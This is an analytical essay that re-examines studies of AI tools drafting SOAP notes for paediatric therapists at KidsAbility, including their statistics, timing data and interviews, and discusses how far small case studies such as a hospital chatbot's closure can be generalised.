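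These comments about workload can be checked against figures in the paper by DiMaio and colleagues. Therapists at the centre spend about 50% more time on administrative work for clients than with the clients themselves, and progress notes take about a third as long as direct care. For every 60 minutes with children, a therapist would therefore spend about 90 minutes on administration, including 20 on progress notes. The notes account for about 22% of the administrative work, so the interviewees were probably right that most of the administrative burden comes from other tasks.

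Based on the same figures, software that wrote every note instantly would cut the 150 minutes of work to 130, so a note-writing tool could let therapists see at most about 15% more children. Halving the time spent on notes would make room for about 7% more. These estimates use the centre's own data and assume that managers would fill the freed time with appointments. Still, a few interviews before the pilot could have prompted someone to do this calculation.

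The evidence for the third theme is more mixed. Many therapists had built up their own templates over the years, and some felt pressured to use the tools. One estimated that they bypassed the tool 50% to 75% of the time because they lacked the energy to fix another draft. The researchers do not report how many others did the same.

### Notes written for the model

The most informative finding, under the fourth theme, was that the tool added a step to some therapists' workflow, which it was meant to shorten. Some who normally wrote sparse scratch notes, or none, began writing fuller ones solely to give the model something to work with. Others typed a nearly finished SOAP note and had the software rearrange it. One therapist, who usually scribbled on paper, reasoned that if they had to type the notes up for the model they "may as well just type it into SOAP format".

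Therapists gave reasons for writing so much. Many doubted that the model could handle their usual scratch notes, and they feared that the custom model would make things up if given a short input. They also knew what they wanted the note to contain, and one found it too much effort to explain this to the software.

They had seen errors that justified some of this caution. One therapist said the software changed a note that a child was anxious to say that the child had anxiety, which reads like a diagnosis. Another found that a family's reports appeared as the therapist's own observations, and that both models had dropped recommendations. A third said the software moved family updates into the plan and left the subjective section empty. These accounts show that the errors occurred, but not how often.

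The centre's administrative staff recruited the interviewees, and KidsAbility helped to fund the research, which might have encouraged polite answers, but the criticism was still blunt. Kupferschmidt and colleagues use FITT to attribute the problems to a poor fit between therapists, tasks and technology. They also question whether language models are ready for harder clinical work, which goes well beyond what evidence from ten users at one centre can support.

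### How the note scores led to two verdicts

Amenyo and colleagues compared 432 notes, 108 of each of four types. Four experienced clinicians scored every note from 1 to 3 on each of clarity, completeness, concision, relevance and organisation, so a note's total could range from 5 to 15. The researchers then averaged the 1,728 totals by rater and note type.

| Rater | Human-written | Copilot, edited | Custom, unedited | Custom, edited |
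|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.80 | 12.57 | 12.97 | 13.21 |
| 2 | 12.92 | 13.94 | 13.73 | 14.27 |
| 3 | 8.19 | 11.44 | 11.20 | 11.70 |
| 4 | 12.06 (probably 13.05) | 13.38 | 12.73 | 13.32 |

The paper reports the fourth rater's average score for human-written notes as 12.06. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's overall mean, median, standard deviation and significance test all fit 13.05 but not 12.06. With 13.05, three raters rather than all four scored the human-written notes lowest, and the fourth scored them slightly above the unedited custom notes.

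The researchers tested these 16 averages with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between types of note with the variation within each type:

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between types}}{\text{variation within types}} = \frac{2.06}{2.15} = 0.96$$

An F near 1 means the types differ no more than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.45, and the team concluded that the notes were "largely comparable".

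The trouble is that most of the variation within each type had nothing to do with the notes. Rater 3 marked everything low and rater 2 marked everything high. Because every rater scored all four types, an analysis can subtract this difference in strictness. About five-sixths of the variation within types then disappears, and what remains is about 0.48 instead of 2.15:

$$F = \frac{2.06}{0.48} \approx 4.3$$

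This gives a p-value of about 0.04. With the misprinted figure, F is about 8.6 and p is about 0.005. Either way, the four types differ significantly at the usual 0.05 level.

Comparing only the edited custom notes with the human-written ones gives a less certain answer. The custom notes scored higher by 1.41, 1.35 and 3.51 points with the first three raters, and by 0.27 with the fourth. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

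$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.64}{1.36/\sqrt{4}} \approx 2.4$$

With four raters (three degrees of freedom), the p-value is about 0.095. If 12.06 were correct, the fourth difference would be 1.26, t would be about 3.5 and p about 0.04. The misprint therefore changes whether this comparison meets the conventional 0.05 threshold, which is a good reason not to rely much on the threshold. All four raters preferred the edited custom notes, but by very different amounts.

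Even the original test could not have shown that the notes were comparable. A high p-value means that a study failed to detect a difference, and a small or badly analysed study often misses a real one. A larger sample of notes would have done little for the test, though Amenyo and colleagues suggest it might have revealed subtler differences. The test would still have compared 16 averages from four raters, two of them lenient, one strict and one in between.

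The averaging also affected the researchers' conclusion that AI produces more consistent notes. They based this on the smaller standard deviations of the AI-assisted notes, about 1.1 against 2.28 for human-written ones. But these figures measure how far apart the four raters' averages were, and the 2.28 is large mainly because rater 3 disliked the human-written notes so much.

DiMaio and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 256 notes, 64 of each type. They analysed each criterion separately and counted every rating as an observation, so they had about 1,000 ratings per criterion instead of 16 averages. Edited custom notes scored higher than human-written ones on clarity, completeness, relevance and organisation (p < 0.001 for each). The gap was largest for completeness, where edited custom notes averaged 2.61 out of 3 and human-written ones averaged 1.94. Both types averaged 2.57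 on conciseness, while Copilot's notes averaged 2.34. Therapists told the developers that Copilot's notes contained more "fluff".

Their analysis accounted for strictness but still overstates the certainty of its results. Four ratings of one note are not four independent pieces of evidence about that type of note, and the size of the gap between types varied between raters, most of all for clarity. The tiny p-values therefore support a conclusion about these four raters but are weaker evidence of what other clinicians would think. Generalising to other raters requires comparing the gap with how much it varies from rater to rater. The re-analysis above does this, and its p-values are much larger.

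The raters also agreed only weakly about individual notes. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater's scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.41 depending on the criterion, and the reliability of all four raters' average ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. That is adequate for comparing types of note but a poor basis for judging one therapist's work.

### Whether the two papers share their ratings

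DiMaio and colleagues credit the scoring to a separate research group and cite Amenyo's (2025) master's thesis about the same 432 notes, *Bridging Technology and Therapy*. In both papers, four clinicians scored the same four types of note on the same five criteria. The five criterion averages that DiMaio and colleagues report can be added up and compared with the earlier totals.

| Type of note | Amenyo and colleagues, 108 notes each | DiMaio and colleagues, 64 notes each |
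|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 11.49 | 11.42 |
| Copilot, edited | 12.83 | 12.93 |
| Custom, unedited | 12.66 | 12.69 |
| Custom, edited | 13.12 | 13.13 |

No pair of totals differs by more than 0.1. The 256 notes are almost certainly part of the 432, although neither paper states this. A reviewer who counted the papers as two studies, one that found no difference and one that found a large difference, would be counting the same clinicians' opinions twice. In the thesis, Amenyo concludes that there were "some differences" and that edited AI notes consistently had the highest ratings, which is the closest of the three conclusions to what the scores support.

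### Why the AI-assisted notes may have scored higher

Neither scoring exercise tested whether the notes were true. Amenyo and colleagues based their rubric on the PDQI-9, an established instrument for judging clinical notes, but kept only five criteria and dropped correctness, one of the instrument's nine dimensions. The raters had not attended the sessions either, so a note that described an anxious child as a child with anxiety could earn full marks for being clear, concise and well organised. The interviewed therapists could spot such an error because they had met the child.

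The higher scores may also have causes other than the software. Therapists who wrote an unusually full scratch note for the model had already done some of the work of making the final note complete, and the AI-assisted notes gained most in completeness. Therapists also knew that these notes were part of a pilot, whereas the human-written notes came from the centre's records, which went back to January 2023. Some therapists told the interviewers that they abandoned the worst drafts and wrote those notes themselves, so those drafts may never have reached the raters.

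Blinding was imperfect too. DiMaio and colleagues acknowledge that raters could sometimes have guessed a note's source, because human-written notes varied more in style. A rater who liked the tidy layout of the AI-assisted notes might have scored them higher on several criteria.

The interviews and the text measurements suggest different amounts of editing. DiMaio and colleagues compared 64 custom drafts with their edited versions and found an average word-overlap score of 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two versions used the same words. The score for two-word sequences was 0.58. The researchers describe this as light editing, but the scores are consistent with a therapist changing a fair amount of the wording. One interviewee recalled editing everything back to their usual format. The scores also don't measure how long the editing took, and a therapist may need a minute to decide that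 one sentence is wrong.

### How long the notes took

DiMaio and colleagues collected two kinds of timing data. During the pilot, therapists filled in a form after each note, estimating how long it had taken. Later, a researcher timed four therapists as they wrote notes in online meetings, choosing at random whether they would write each note with the custom model or by hand.

| Measurement | Custom model | Comparison |
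|---|---|---|
| Therapists' estimates during the pilot | 13.83 minutes (73 notes) | Copilot: 14.08 minutes (190 notes) |
| Therapists' estimates after coaching | 7.6 minutes (n = 6) | None |
| Observed in online meetings | 9.55 minutes (10 notes) | By hand: 7.84 minutes (8 notes) |
| Observed, without two unusual notes | 8.76 minutes | By hand: 8.38 minutes |

The pilot's estimates show that the two tools took about the same time. They can't show whether either tool saved time, because therapists did not fill in the same form for notes written by hand. The fall from 190 forms to 73 could mean that therapists used the second tool less. It could also mean that they grew tired of the forms, since Amenyo and colleagues had 108 edited custom notes to score.

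In her master's thesis, *Creation of a Custom Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, DiMaio (2024) reported that therapists' average documentation time with the tool fell 45% after coaching, from 13.8 minutes to 7.6. But therapists who wrote by hand while a researcher timed them took 7.84 minutes, only 14 seconds longer than the coached users reported. The two figures come from different methods and very few notes, so it isn't safe to conclude that the tool saved or lost time. The large improvement after coaching may mostly show that therapists had been using the tool inefficiently before.

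The observed notes are a fairer comparison because a researcher assigned the method at random. If each note is treated as independent, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 1.6 minutes saved per note to about 5 minutes lost. DiMaio and colleagues had 10 notes of one kind and 8 of the other, and they estimate that they would need 176 of each to detect a moderate difference.

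The observed sessions also differed from normal work because researchers asked the therapists not to type anything, even a scratch note, before the meeting began. The measured time therefore included typing the notes. That was correct for therapists who usually write on paper, since the tool requires extra typing from them. Therapists who already type during sessions would have done that work anyway, so including it made the tool look slower than it would be in practice.

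### The mechanism that interviews and timing both found

The developers noticed that some therapists got much more out of the custom model than others. KidsAbility's innovation team found that the two who reported saving the most time gave the model much shorter scratch notes. The others wrote long inputs that already resembled a finished SOAP note, so the model could do little except rearrange them.

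The team then coached six therapists individually to write less. In one session, a therapist who had been spending 10 minutes on a scratch note wrote a sparse one in a minute and finished the whole process in about 6.5 minutes. Three of the four therapists in the later timed sessions had received this coaching, but they had gone back to writing long, detailed inputs.

Here the interviews and the timing data support each other well. The developers could see what therapists typed and how long it took, but they could only suggest reasons for the relapse. They suggested that therapists had learned to write detailed inputs while using Copilot, whose analysis and plan sections were poor when the input was short. They also suggested that the artificial scratch notes used in training had biased the custom model towards fuller inputs. The interviewees gave further reasons. They feared invented content,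 were legally responsible for the note and wanted to keep it in their own words. Coaching therapists to write shorter inputs would not remove any of these reasons.

The studies that agree used different methods, but they drew largely on the same ten therapists, and their teams were not fully separate. Brendan Wylie-Toal co-wrote both the scoring paper and the developers' paper, and Kupferschmidt and colleagues thank him and the centre's innovation team for their help. The finding is therefore strong evidence about this pilot but weaker evidence about other clinics.

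A short input saves time because the model fills in what the therapist left out. But it can only do so from patterns in past notes, so the therapist must check every added detail against memory. Neither scoring exercise separated notes that began with a short input from those that began with a long one, so nobody knows whether short inputs produce notes that are as good or as accurate. DiMaio and colleagues propose limiting the number of words therapists can enter, but the interviews suggest that some therapists would respond by writing the note themselves.

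A better test would randomly assign therapists to write a short or a long input for each session, and have someone who had watched the session check the final note for errors. It would need far more notes than the 18 that researchers timed, but comparing the errors could show whether the therapists' caution is justified.

### Trying a recording instead

KidsAbility also piloted AutoScribe, a commercial AI scribe from MutuoHealth that works from a transcript of the session, without a scratch note. Tuinstra (2025) reports in *Analysis of Limitations of AI Tools for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology Documentation* that it helped some of the centre's therapy disciplines but gave speech-language therapists particular trouble. DiMaio and colleagues also describe mixed success in early tests of a transcription-based system.

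Recording also fits the work poorly. Therapists often can't record in a classroom full of other children. Much of what they say to a young child is play or encouragement that doesn't belong in the note, and they don't say aloud much of what they observe, such as how a child holds a cup. In speech therapy, how a child pronounces a word matters as much as which word it is, but a transcript contains only the words.

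Tuinstra interviewed the speech-language therapists who had tried AutoScribe and sorted their complaints into problems with the transcript and problems with the drafted note. She worked on each separately, using ten recorded appointments. A modified transcription system did not produce significantly better transcripts, so she tested changes to the note-writing stage on transcripts made by hand. Giving a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, templates and definitions from speech therapy improved its notes, although it tended to repeat information from earlier notes when she supplied them as examples. She also tested a way of scoring a child's pronunciation from the audio, and the model could make correct statements about the pronunciation when given those scores.

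The clinicians had little time to evaluate the notes, and ten appointments are too few to show how well the system would work in routine use. But the interviews explained why the pilot was disappointing, and the developer learned from them which part of the software to take apart. KidsAbility reports that it plans to refine the speech therapy tool, extend it to referrals and progress reports, and connect it to the health record. The last two plans respond to the occupational therapists' complaint that SOAP notes were only one part of the paperwork.

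| Study | What it established | What it missed | Evidence about long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupferschmidt and colleagues: interviews | Why some therapists rewrote or abandoned drafts; kinds of error that occurred; frustration with other paperwork | How common the errors and abandoned drafts were; minutes saved or lost | Some therapists wrote a fuller note just for the model |
| Amenyo and colleagues: scored notes | Edited custom notes had the highest average score from four raters | The difference between types that strict and lenient raters obscured; whether notes were correct | None |
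| DiMaio and colleagues: scored notes, estimates and timing | Edited custom notes beat human-written ones on four of five criteria for the same raters; no clear saving of time | Whether notes were correct; the quality of notes made from short inputs | The fastest users wrote little, and coached therapists went back to writing a lot |

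## What a small study can establish within its site and beyond it

Kupferschmidt and colleagues interviewed all ten therapists who tried the AI tools at KidsAbility, so their results for that group have no sampling error. If seven had said the drafts didn't help, the share of the pilot's users who held that view would have been exactly 70%. Sampling becomes a problem when a reader wants to apply the results to anyone else, such as the centre's other therapists or the staff of another clinic.

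### Explaining what happened at one site

One credible instance is enough to establish that a problem exists. A therapist reported that the software had turned a remark about an anxious child into a statement that the child had anxiety. If nine colleagues never saw this error, that would suggest only that it doesn't happen every time. The therapist may have misremembered, but comparing the draft with a saved copy of the scratch note would settle that.

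A small study can often also show how a problem arises. At KidsAbility, the interviews and the developers' observations both supported the link between therapists' fear of invented details and their long inputs, which left the model with little to do.

Choosing between explanations is harder because several may fit the same outcome. Researchers can use process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the researcher's hypotheses. They list the rival explanations, work out what traces each should have left, and look for those traces in the dated record.

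In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is right. Failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing only keeps it under consideration. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very hard to account for if the explanation were wrong. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it counts less against it, since a guilty person may have thrown the gun away. Collier illustrates both tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in his curry. Only a member of the horse trainer's household could have done this, so the case against an outside suspect fails a hoop test, and the drugged curry is a smoking gun for the household's involvement.

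Queries to ChatAI rose fourfold after the innovation centre moved licences to junior doctors and nurses. The explanation that the hospital closed ChatAI because staff had no use for a chatbot therefore fails a hoop test, since it predicts that use would stay low whoever held the licences. It remains possible that too few people wanted the chatbot to justify its price, because use could still have been low after the fourfold rise.

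A second explanation is that ChatAI lost users because it lost its link to the rosters. The smoking gun is that many active users switched to the hospital's new official roster app after ChatAI could no longer tell them the right person to call. The switch alone would be weaker evidence, because staff might have moved to the official app even if the link had kept working. Their reason for switching ties it to the lost link. Collier makes a similar point about a surgical knife that Holmes finds on the dead trainer. The knife is a smoking gun if such knives are extraordinary in that setting, but only a weak hint if they are merely unusual.

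The evidence supports the claim that the lost link drove users away. It doesn't establish that this caused the closure, because the innovation centre also weighed the cost of the service and noticed that other systems were already replacing some of its functions. Minutes showing that managers would have renewed the licences if use had held up would be strong evidence that the lost link caused the closure.

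In an addendum written in 2019, Collier recommends supplementing these tests with Bayesian methods, which replace the pass-or-fail categories with probabilities. The researcher estimates how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

The following invented figures show the effect on a researcher who starts out thinking an explanation is 50% likely.

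| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance of the evidence if false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

The researcher still has to guess the two probabilities, so the formula cannot strengthen a weak case. But using it requires the researcher to state how surprising a piece of evidence would be under a rival explanation, and readers can then dispute that estimate.

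Confirming one cause of ChatAI's decline also does not rule out the others. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with the point that two explanations may be coincident, meaning that each contributes to the outcome independently. Slow approval of uploads and the new shared folders could both have led staff to stop using ChatAI, whether or not the rosters did too. Usage records for each department might separate the causes, because some departments never started sharing files through the folders. If staff in those departments stopped using ChatAI just as quickly as staff elsewhere, the folders probably mattered little.

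### From a sample to a frequency

Statistical generalisation means using a sample to estimate the frequency or average of something in a population. Its advantage is that researchers can state a margin of error, but they must define the population and choose people from it more or less at random, which few interview studies do. Even with a random sample, ten or twenty interviews establish little about frequency.

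Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users and a researcher interviews *n* of them, chosen at random. Each interviewee has a chance of 1 − *p* of not having met the problem, so the chance that at least one has met it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of users affected | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 40 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
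| 25% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Twenty interviews will probably turn up a problem that affects 10% of users but probably miss one that affects 1%, which would be 60 people in a hospital with 6,000 users.

The table's figures hold only if everyone who has encountered the problem mentions it. If only half do, a problem that affects 10% of users is as hard to find as one that affects 5% and is always mentioned, and the chance of hearing about it in twenty interviews falls from 88% to 64%. For an error that users never notice, such as a plausible but false sentence in a note, the chance could be close to zero however many people the researcher interviews.

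The same formula gives an upper limit when nobody reports a problem. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 20 interviewed users reports a safety problem, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of all users who have met one is about 14%. Dividing three by the number of interviews gives a good approximation, here 15%. The result is therefore compatible with one user in eight having met a safety problem.

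Favourable counts are just as imprecise. If seven of ten randomly chosen users say a tool helps them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users runs from about 35% to 93%, so "most users found it helpful" could describe a tool that helps only about a third of them. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports that all eight pilot users understood simulated consultations better after a redesign. If those eight had been a random sample, the 95% lower bound would be 69%, so nearly a third of similar users might have noticed no improvement. The team then ran a randomised trial, which is the right response to an encouraging result from eight people.

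A small site can improve these odds because the interviews cover a larger share of its users. If four of a clinic's 40 users have met a problem, 20 interviews have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four, compared with 88% in a very large hospital where the same share of users have met it.

Clustering usually lowers the chance of finding a problem. Sim, Saunders and colleagues point out in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?* that the formula treats interviewees as independent, whereas people in one organisation share experiences and relationships. Snowball sampling increases this dependence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a problem always affects whole teams and the twenty interviewees come from five teams of four. The interviews then count as only five independent ones, so the chance of finding a problem that affects a tenth of teams drops to 41%.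 If nobody reports the problem, the upper bound on its prevalence rises from 14% to 45%. Real clinics probably fall between complete independence and this extreme.

Differences between clinics matter even more. If a tool causes trouble for half the users at one clinic in five and for nobody at the others, and the clinics are equally large, 10% of all users have trouble. A researcher who interviews one person at each of twenty randomly chosen clinics has an 88% chance of hearing about it, compared with about 20% for one who interviews twenty people at a single randomly chosen clinic. The single-clinic researcher will conclude either that half of users have the problem or that almost none do.

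More interviews at the same clinic would not correct either mistake. The usual formula for the variance between *k* clinics, with a result $x_i$ from each, is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The formula for variation between clinics divides by *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of clinics, so it is undefined for a single clinic. A single-site study can report differences between its nurses and its doctors, but it provides no information about how much clinics differ from one another.

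### Whether themes can be counted

Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, turned this arithmetic into a planning tool. Existing advice on the number of participants ranged from about two to over 400, and some of it was no use before a study began. A researcher who uses their tool chooses three numbers: how common the rarest theme worth finding is, how many instances of it the study needs, and the chance of finding that many. The chance of at least two instances is

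$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For a theme that 10% of people hold, the chance that at least two participants will express it is 80% in a study of 29 people and 26% in a study of ten. Fugard and Potts present this calculation as a practical aid to use alongside other considerations and warn against treating it as a ritual requirement.

In *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, Braun and Clarke replied that Fugard and Potts's tool rests on a mistaken idea of what a theme is. They wrote that Fugard and Potts treat themes as diamonds scattered in the sand, waiting to be picked up, whereas a theme is more like a cake, which does not exist until someone combines the ingredients. They also hold that whether a theme helps to answer the research question matters more than how often it occurs, and that larger samples can make it harder to do justice to each account. They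 feared that the tool would be treated as an authority and used to overrule researchers who work this way.

Emmel (2015), in *Themes, variables, and the limits to calculating sample size in qualitative research*, objected that the sample-size tool treats a theme as a variable whose prevalence is known before the study begins. Sim and colleagues add that a researcher's definition of a theme often changes during the analysis, so a remark that counted as an instance in the third interview may not count by the fifteenth. The required number of interviews is also sensitive to the guess about prevalence. To have a 95% chance of hearing a theme at least once, a researcher needs 19 interviews if 15% of people hold it and 29 if 10% do.

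These objections are sound for interpretive themes, but they don't apply to detecting events. Kupferschmidt and colleagues analysed their interviews using Braun and Clarke's six-phase procedure. One of their themes, that therapists need flexible tools and the freedom to decide when to use them, is an interpretation of many different remarks, so it makes little sense to ask how likely ten interviews were to contain it. One therapist also said that both models had dropped the recommendations from a note. Whether that happened was settled before any researcher arrived, so the formula applies to it. Braun and Clarke come close to conceding this when they allow that the formula may be of some use in studies where several coders apply a fixed codebook.

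A hospital that wants to know whether a pilot is likely to reveal a particular kind of failure should therefore do the calculation, preferably with a low guess for how many users will notice it. The calculation isn't needed for a study of what a tool means to nurses. Ethics committees and funders still want a sample size in advance, and Sim and colleagues suggest giving them a provisional upper limit and explaining how the team will decide when to stop.

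### Carrying an explanation to another hospital

A case study can be useful beyond its site even if it does not estimate how often something happens. In passages quoted by BetterEvaluation, Robert Yin compares case studies to experiments, which generalise "to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes". He calls this kind of inference from a case analytic generalisation, and describes two steps. The researcher first shows how the findings bear on a theory or a theoretical sequence of events, then applies that theory to other situations where similar events might occur.

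For ChatAI, the first step could yield the proposition that a tool loses its users when the hospital replaces the system that supplies the tool's most important data and the new system doesn't connect to it. The second step is to look for other tools in the same position. One is the warning system for deteriorating patients, because a change to other hospital equipment, the troponin test, spoiled its input.

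The Canadian emergency department that relied on printed histories is a less exact match. *Bridging the Gap* attributes the need for printouts to poor interoperability, meaning that the AI tool and the department's other systems could not easily exchange data. Because the tool lacked a good link from the start, the case supports the broader idea that poor links hinder use, but it can't show what happens when a working link breaks.

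A project described in *Increasing Use of a Postpartum and Newborn Chatbot* depended on an outside supplier whose continuing hosting fees limited what the clinics could sustain once the project's funding ended. The project team suggests using tools that come with a hospital's existing licences. This case makes it more plausible that hosting costs contributed to ChatAI's closure, although both projects could equally belong to a small minority of chatbots with this problem.

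One objection to analytic generalisation is that it applies only where the theory does. According to *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization*, a better name would be "theory-carried generalization", since the generalisation depends on the theory and the new case must fall within the theory's scope. Researchers rarely state that scope. The proposition about rosters might hold only for tools that staff can easily replace with a phone app. If a sepsis alert lost its laboratory data, staff might keep using it and receive worse alerts, which would be more dangerous than if they stopped using it.

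Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, is more sceptical about theory. He argues that the study of human affairs has produced no predictive theory and probably cannot, so concrete knowledge of cases is more valuable. If he is right, a hospital can use Yin's second step only to decide where to look for trouble. That is still useful, and probably the most the ChatAI evidence can support.

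A proposition can also be too broad to disprove. Yeow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot assume their findings apply fully to other places, but they describe their main conclusion as pertinent to all healthcare organisations that adopt new technology. They conclude that a tool must stay aligned with the people, processes and infrastructure around it as these change. An analyst can call any successful tool aligned and can always find something that was misaligned when a tool fails. The narrower proposition about lost data is more valuable because a hospital could show it to be false, for example by replacing its roster system and finding that people kept using the chatbot.

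### Transferability and the reader's judgement

Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, writing about standards for qualitative research in the 1980s, left generalising to the reader. Transferability is a reader's judgement, based on a detailed description, that a finding applies to another setting. Researchers cannot know every hospital where someone might read their paper, so on this view they should describe their own site well and leave the comparison to people who know the other setting.

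The approach is useful because a manager who reads about ChatAI can ask whether an outside agency must approve each upload at their own hospital, which Yeow and colleagues could not know. But the manager may also be misled by a superficial similarity, such as the number of beds, and nobody checks the comparison. The paper may omit the feature that matters, because journals limit length and researchers withhold details to protect participants. A reader who has already decided to buy a tool can easily conclude that a failure elsewhere does not apply.

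Yeow and colleagues write that their use of sociotechnical theory aids "transferability, or conceptual generalizability", but these are two different ideas. Theory helps with analytic generalisation, while a reader judging transferability mostly needs facts about the site. Researchers could help by listing the conditions each finding depended on, such as who supplied the data and what staff could use instead of the tool. Readers could then compare those conditions with their own and would be less likely to rely on a general impression.

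### "Always works" and "usually fails"

One case can refute a universal claim. Flyvbjerg cites the philosopher Karl Popper's example that a single black swan disproves the statement that all swans are white. He considers case studies well suited to finding such exceptions, because close examination often reveals what is not visible from a distance. The ChatAI case refutes the claim that any tool that succeeds in a pilot will succeed across the hospital.

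A supplier could reply that the hospital did not run the tool properly, but the claim would then be that the tool works wherever the hospital keeps its rosters connected and its content up to date. A buyer would learn more from that claim than from the original one.

The same case cannot support the claim that such tools usually fail. Even if only 5% of hospital chatbots failed, a researcher picking one at random would have a 5% chance of picking a failure. To reject the possibility that half or fewer fail, at the conventional 5% level, a researcher would need five randomly chosen projects that all failed. At a 50% failure rate, the chance of five failures in a row is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, while the chance of four is just over 6%. ChatAI was also not chosen at random. Researchers write about the projects they have access to, and a dramatic closure is more likely to interest a journal than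 a chatbot that keeps working.

Claims about "most" pilots need a different kind of evidence. Digital Health Insights (2025) reports an analysis by MIT's Project NANDA in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed to deliver measurable business value, and applies it to hospitals. The analysis drew on interviews from 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and 300 publicly disclosed projects. This is much more than one case, but publicly disclosed projects are not a random sample, and the companies were not mainly hospitals. The 95% figure also depends on how failure is defined. The Brussels assistant could count as a failure under that definition because its developers chose not to measure time savings, even though more than 500 people were using it every week.

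A single case can therefore matter to science, as defenders of case studies argue, but their critics are right that it cannot show how often something happens. Yeow and colleagues were suitably careful in writing that successful small pilots "may not translate" into success on a large scale.

### Whether note-writing is a critical case

Flyvbjerg argues that a researcher can learn more from a single case by choosing it well. He defines a critical case as one with strategic importance for the general problem. For example, an occupational medicine clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains, so it studied one workplace that met every safety regulation. Damage there would make damage likely at workplaces that took less care. The argument works because exposure to solvents is the one thing that matters, and the clinic knew that exposure was low at the workplace it chose.

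Flyvbjerg also describes misjudging a critical case. He studied urban planning in the Danish city of Aalborg because he believed rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. He reasoned that if planners gave way to powerful interests even in Aalborg, they would do so everywhere. Halfway through the research, he realised that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also far more powerful than its counterparts elsewhere. Weak planning in Aalborg would therefore be little evidence of weak planning in cities with less powerful business lobbies. He knew of no rule for identifying a critical case with certainty.

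Kupferschmidt and colleagues make a critical-case argument about KidsAbility. They describe turning scratch notes into SOAP notes as one of the most routine tasks in healthcare. They conclude that if hospitals still struggle with that, people must question whether language models are ready for "more complex and higher-risk applications". This conclusion follows only if note-writing is easier than the other uses in every respect that affects success.

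Their own interviews count against this. Some therapists wrote scratch notes in full sentences, some used shorthand or symbols, and some relied entirely on memory. The centre had no standard for a scratch note, and therapists disagreed about what made a good SOAP note. The software's input was therefore inconsistent or missing, and no single output would have satisfied everyone. The researchers write that this inconsistency makes reliably good results less likely. Staff were also tired of change after moving to a new record system.

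Some tasks with higher stakes are easier in exactly these respects.

| | Therapy notes at KidsAbility | Retinal screening in Thailand | Serious-illness conversations in an emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Scratch notes of every kind, sometimes none | Photographs, with poor ones rejected | Patients' answers to five set questions |
| Agreement on a good output | Therapists differed | A fixed scale of severity | A completed conversation, though its quality is harder to judge |
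| Cost of an error | Usually a correction, but sometimes a false record | Disease that goes untreated | Distress or false information for a patient |

The last column describes *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, in which Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant that leads patients through a short, structured conversation about their values. Of 55 patients, 49 completed it and 46 found it acceptable. Most people would consider this at least as risky as writing up a session with a child, but the assistant controlled the order of the questions, while KidsAbility's models had to work with whatever the therapist typed.

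Those results do not show that the assistant is safe. Rahman and colleagues recorded one case of invented medical information and two in which the assistant kept repeating a question, and its emotional tone was sometimes wrong. If each of the 55 patients counts as an independent trial, one case of invented information is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 10%. But the study is a reason to doubt that trouble with a routine task predicts trouble with a higher-stakes one, since a task where errors do more harm is not necessarily harder.

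A second weakness in the argument is that Kupferschmidt and colleagues trace the trouble mainly to poor fit with the work, and explicitly not to poor language generation. Raters in the study by Amenyo and colleagues also gave the edited AI notes higher average scores than the human-written ones. Poor fit at one centre is weak evidence about what the same models could do in a different workflow.

The researchers could reasonably reply that many harder uses would involve the same missing information and professional disagreement, and that errors would have worse consequences. Their warning applies well to drafting a discharge summary from scattered records, for example. It applies much less well to tasks with standard inputs and an agreed answer, where the consequences of errors are reason enough for caution without any inference from therapy notes. As with Aalborg, the site differed from others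 in a way that mattered and that nobody had measured beforehand.

### How long the findings last

A finding can stop being true at its own site. KidsAbility's therapists used a small custom model and a 2024 version of Copilot, and much better models exist now. A newer model might never describe an anxious child as a child with anxiety, and most current assistants would not have ChatAI's trouble with the pharmacy's PDF files.

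Findings about hospital procedures may well last longer than findings about a particular model, because better models do not remove the need for contracts and upload approvals. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*, published in 2025, reports that contracting for the chest-scan tools took four to ten months longer than planned. A more accurate tool would have faced the same delay. With a better model, KidsAbility's therapists would still be legally responsible for their notes, and a classroom full of children would still be a poor place to write or record.

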